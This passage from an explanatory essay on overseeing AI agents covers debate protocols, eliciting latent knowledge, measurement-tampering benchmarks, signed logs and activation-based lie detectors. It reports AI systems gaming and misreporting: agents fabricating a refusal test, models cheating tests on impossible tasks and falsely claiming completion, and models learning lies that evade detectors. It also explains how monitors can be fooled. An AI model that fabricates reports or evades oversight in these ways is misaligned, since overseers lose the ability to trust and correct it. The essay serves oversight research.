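They also describe a weakness that involves chance. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a long random process. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each is plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. For example, one coin landing heads is unremarkable, but 20 heads in a row happens about once in a million tries. A judge who follows the debate down to a single toss will see nothing wrong. The honest debater can sometimes point to a total that looks wrong, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total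 always exists.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Early tests of debate with human debaters exposed a simpler trick, in which a liar uses a vague term and decides what it meant only after hearing the objection. *Cross-examination* makes this harder when the debaters are AI systems. The software saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen how the debate continued. The copy works much like a second prover who cannot hear the first, and in theory this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Cross-examination catches liars who improvise, but it is unlikely to catch an agent that wrote all its files before the debate, because the saved copy has the same files.

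When researchers tested debate on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer where the opponent knew there was a mistake but could not find it. The researchers called this an *obfuscated argument*.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, is a simple example. Quick tests can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can choose some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number.

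Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 steps and one hidden mistake. An opponent who doesn't know where the mistake is can only guess. A judge who checks one random step will find that step sound 99 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a correct argument, so a sound step favours the argument being correct by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. The judge would have to check 90 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the mistake. The results about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, a judge may be able to trust only those conclusions whose whole argument the debaters had time to write out.

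The fabricated refusal test differs from an obfuscated argument because the agent knows exactly what it invented. An opponent who could see the agent's internal activity would know too. Irving and colleagues suggest giving debaters this access to each other, which they say would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob could then be certain that nobody sent request 217, but he would still need evidence to show the judge.

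In 2025, researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*, a method that discourages obfuscated arguments without requiring anyone to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until it reaches a question that a person can answer. Roughly speaking, she is rewarded for showing whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. If she has built an obfuscated argument, she does not know where the mistake is, and Bob only has to give probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the correct ones. Her guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, and her expected reward is close to zero. The researchers proved that Bob can do this with about as much computing power as Alice.

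An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires a *stability assumption* that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 90 per cent, but at 99 per cent per step this falls to 37 per cent. Bob could therefore defeat the argument by lowering each step's probability by less than one percentage point. If the stability assumption fails, the method still doesn't reward lying, but it may not reward honest arguments either.

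The researchers proved that stable arguments exist for claims supported by enough independent evidence. It remains an open question how often people can find or recognise such evidence. A judge who mistook the agent's four files for independent evidence would wrongly think that a stable argument supported the refusal test.

### Errors that people and AI systems share

Each of these methods ends with a person answering small questions, and people get some questions wrong in predictable ways. UK AISI has proposed a rule for debates in which the judge is wrong about a small share of questions, say 1 per cent, but nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob commits to a procedure that can overturn the judge's answers to at most 1 per cent of questions. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if that many of the judge's answers were wrong.

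The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which set of questions the 1 per cent is measured over. A judge may be right about 99 per cent of the questions that come up in ordinary work, but the debaters choose which questions the judge sees. If training teaches them to steer towards the other 1 per cent, the judge could be wrong in nearly every debate.

A safety assessment can also go wrong when every small answer is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose AI agents do safety research on its next model. The company combines their findings into one estimate of the probability that the model is *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Ten papers each offer evidence that the model is not scheming. If the company treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely, but all ten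 may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and in that case all ten results would occur even if the model were scheming, the ratio cannot exceed 10. This cap arises for the same reason as in the earlier example of a possible fabricator, though nobody has fabricated anything here.

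Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to three causes. The agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases, and the research relies on common assumptions. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal a link. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two together determine the third.

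Debate does not solve this problem, because it breaks a claim into logical steps and has no good rule for combining probabilities that depend on one another. If Bob attacks the ten papers one at a time, he may lose every exchange, since each paper is sound by itself. He would have to attack how Alice combined them, and the judge would need to understand how the papers' errors are related.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is scheming to sabotage the research, but they report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. One remedy they suggest is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check. A second agent would score the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions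 from it. This should reduce the amount of work people have to check, but a faithful summary of fabricated research would score as well as one of real research.

### When the AI can alter the sensors

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described an extreme case of the problem, which it called *eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A person approves or rejects the AI's plans after seeing what the cameras would show. Some plans protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the screen looks the same. The AI can predict what its plans will do, so it presumably knows which ones protect the diamond, and the problem is getting it to tell the person.

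Developers could train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where people know the answer. But an AI could answer every training question correctly either by reporting what it knows or by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe. These strategies give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases the developers do not know the right answer, so they cannot train the AI on it.

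*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned this into a practical test with four sets of text examples. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether an outcome occurred, but an AI may have altered the measurements instead of achieving the outcome. A detection method starts with trusted examples, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. It must then decide whether the outcome really occurred in each of the untrusted examples where every measurement is positive. The overseer of the refusal test faces almost the same task.

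The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum score. This is mildly encouraging, because when all the measurements are positive, they cannot by themselves distinguish tampering from genuine results. However, the methods could use a model that predicts the measurements accurately, which someone reading four files does not have. They also need trusted examples. A laboratory could create some by watching an agent carry out simple tests, but tampering in a complicated test may look quite different.

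### Channels that the AI does not write

By Jones's Lemma, extra channels protect the overseer only if the deceiver does not control them too. A laboratory can use several kinds of channel, but none is independent in every situation.

Repeating the work is the most direct check. If an overseer reruns a random 5 per cent of an agent's tests, an agent that fabricates 60 reports has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and one that fabricates 20 has a 64 per cent chance. An agent that fabricates a single report escapes 95 per cent of the time, so the overseer should always rerun the tests that matter most. A rerun checks the reported result but not whether the original test took place. If an agent invents a result saying that the new model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and the model does refuse that many, the rerun will match and the overseer will wrongly believe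 that the agent ran the test.

Secure logs can show whether the work took place, but their value depends on which program writes them. A laboratory could have the new model's server digitally sign each request and its answer, instead of storing a copy of the agent's own log. Producing a signature requires a secret key, so an agent without the key could not forge an exchange. If the server also numbered the exchanges, the agent could not run the test thirty times and hide the failures. The agent could still send 400 harmless requests in place of the dangerous ones, but overseers could see this in the signed text.

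Physical checks, such as reading an electricity meter, are harder to fake from inside a computer, but they are usually crude. The power used by 400 requests would probably be too small to distinguish from a data centre's normal variation. A month-long training run on thousands of chips would use enough power to notice, so a meter could help to expose an agent that falsely claimed to have completed one. The agent could get around this by running meaningless jobs that used as much power, as it could to match the computing bill.

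A reviewer trained separately from the agent should be less likely to collude with it or share its blind spots. But developers often train models on similar data with similar methods, so they may still share some. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of fabrications. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss 4 per cent of fabrications. If the second misses 60 per cent of what the first misses, both will miss 12 per cent. Both may also miss every consistent fabrication if they read only the agent's files. An overseer would gain more by giving the second model access to the server's records or having it repeat the test.

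### Detectors that read a model's internal states

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple statistical formula to distinguish the activations that accompany lies from those that accompany truthful answers. Such a *lie detector* looks promising as an independent source of evidence because a model does not write its activations the way it writes a log. But training can change the activations, and developers may be tempted to use the detector in training.

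Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps raters score a model's answers. They built 65,000 examples, each with some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help simulated raters score the rest. The raters gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to the truth and minus 1 to a detected lie. This imitates people who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless the detector prompts them to look more closely.

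They then trained models based on Llama, Meta's family of open models, by having them generate answers and rewarding those that scored well. A model trained with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies lied in 8 per cent of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57 per cent lied in 93 per cent, and almost none of those lies set off the detector. The rate of lying changed suddenly at a detection rate of about 70 to 75 per cent.

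If a detector catches a share *t* of lies and the model cannot tell which, a lie scores an average of 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*. Lying therefore scores better than the truth, which earns 1 point, only if *t* is below a third. The models began lying even when the detector was much better than that, so they had probably learned to word their lies to escape detection.

Two precautions reduced lying. One was to train models only on answers written in advance, without letting them try out their own. These models lied less than 25 per cent of the time with realistic detectors. The other was a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model. The detector still scored many of the evasive answers as more suspicious than honest ones, so a stricter setting could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms.

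Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of answers for the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, to 14 per cent for the largest, though the researchers ran few experiments at that size. This is one of the few results in which oversight improves as models grow, and a second family of models showed a similar but noisier trend. The improvement seems to come partly from larger models being more honest before the final stage of training.

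False alarms were rare when the detector's training examples resembled the new task. When set to catch 90 per cent of lies, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of truthful answers for all models above one billion parameters. False alarms became much more common when the data changed. A detector trained on a different set of questions wrongly flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful answers in one family of models. Another detector was trained on answers written by other AI systems and tested on a model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from a model with eight billion parameters. A laboratory that trained a detector on chat answers and then used it on test reports might well have the same problem.

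Hollinsworth and colleagues studied only lies that contradicted facts in the conversation, and did not test models that write out long reasoning. A detector of this kind also depends on the model having the information that its answer is false. o3 wrote invented placeholders in its memory file and may have lost the note saying they were invented. If so, it may later have lacked that information, and a detector would have had no lie to find.

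In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained 13 models to hide something and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew the truth. Two detectors that read activations had been right more than 80 per cent of the time on ordinary models told to lie. On the trained models, they were right 52 and 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An AI that read the written reasoning was right 82 per cent of the time, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

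An imperfect detector can still help an overseer decide which work to repeat. Suppose an AI fabricates 50 of 1,000 reports and the overseer can rerun only 50 tests. Choosing them at random would expose two or three fabrications. A detector that caught 90 per cent of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest reports would flag about 74, and rerunning 50 of those would expose about 31. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30 per cent, the detector would flag 330 reports and the same 50 reruns would expose only about seven. The overseer should still choose some reruns at random from all the reports, because otherwise nobody would check the fabrications that the detector missed.
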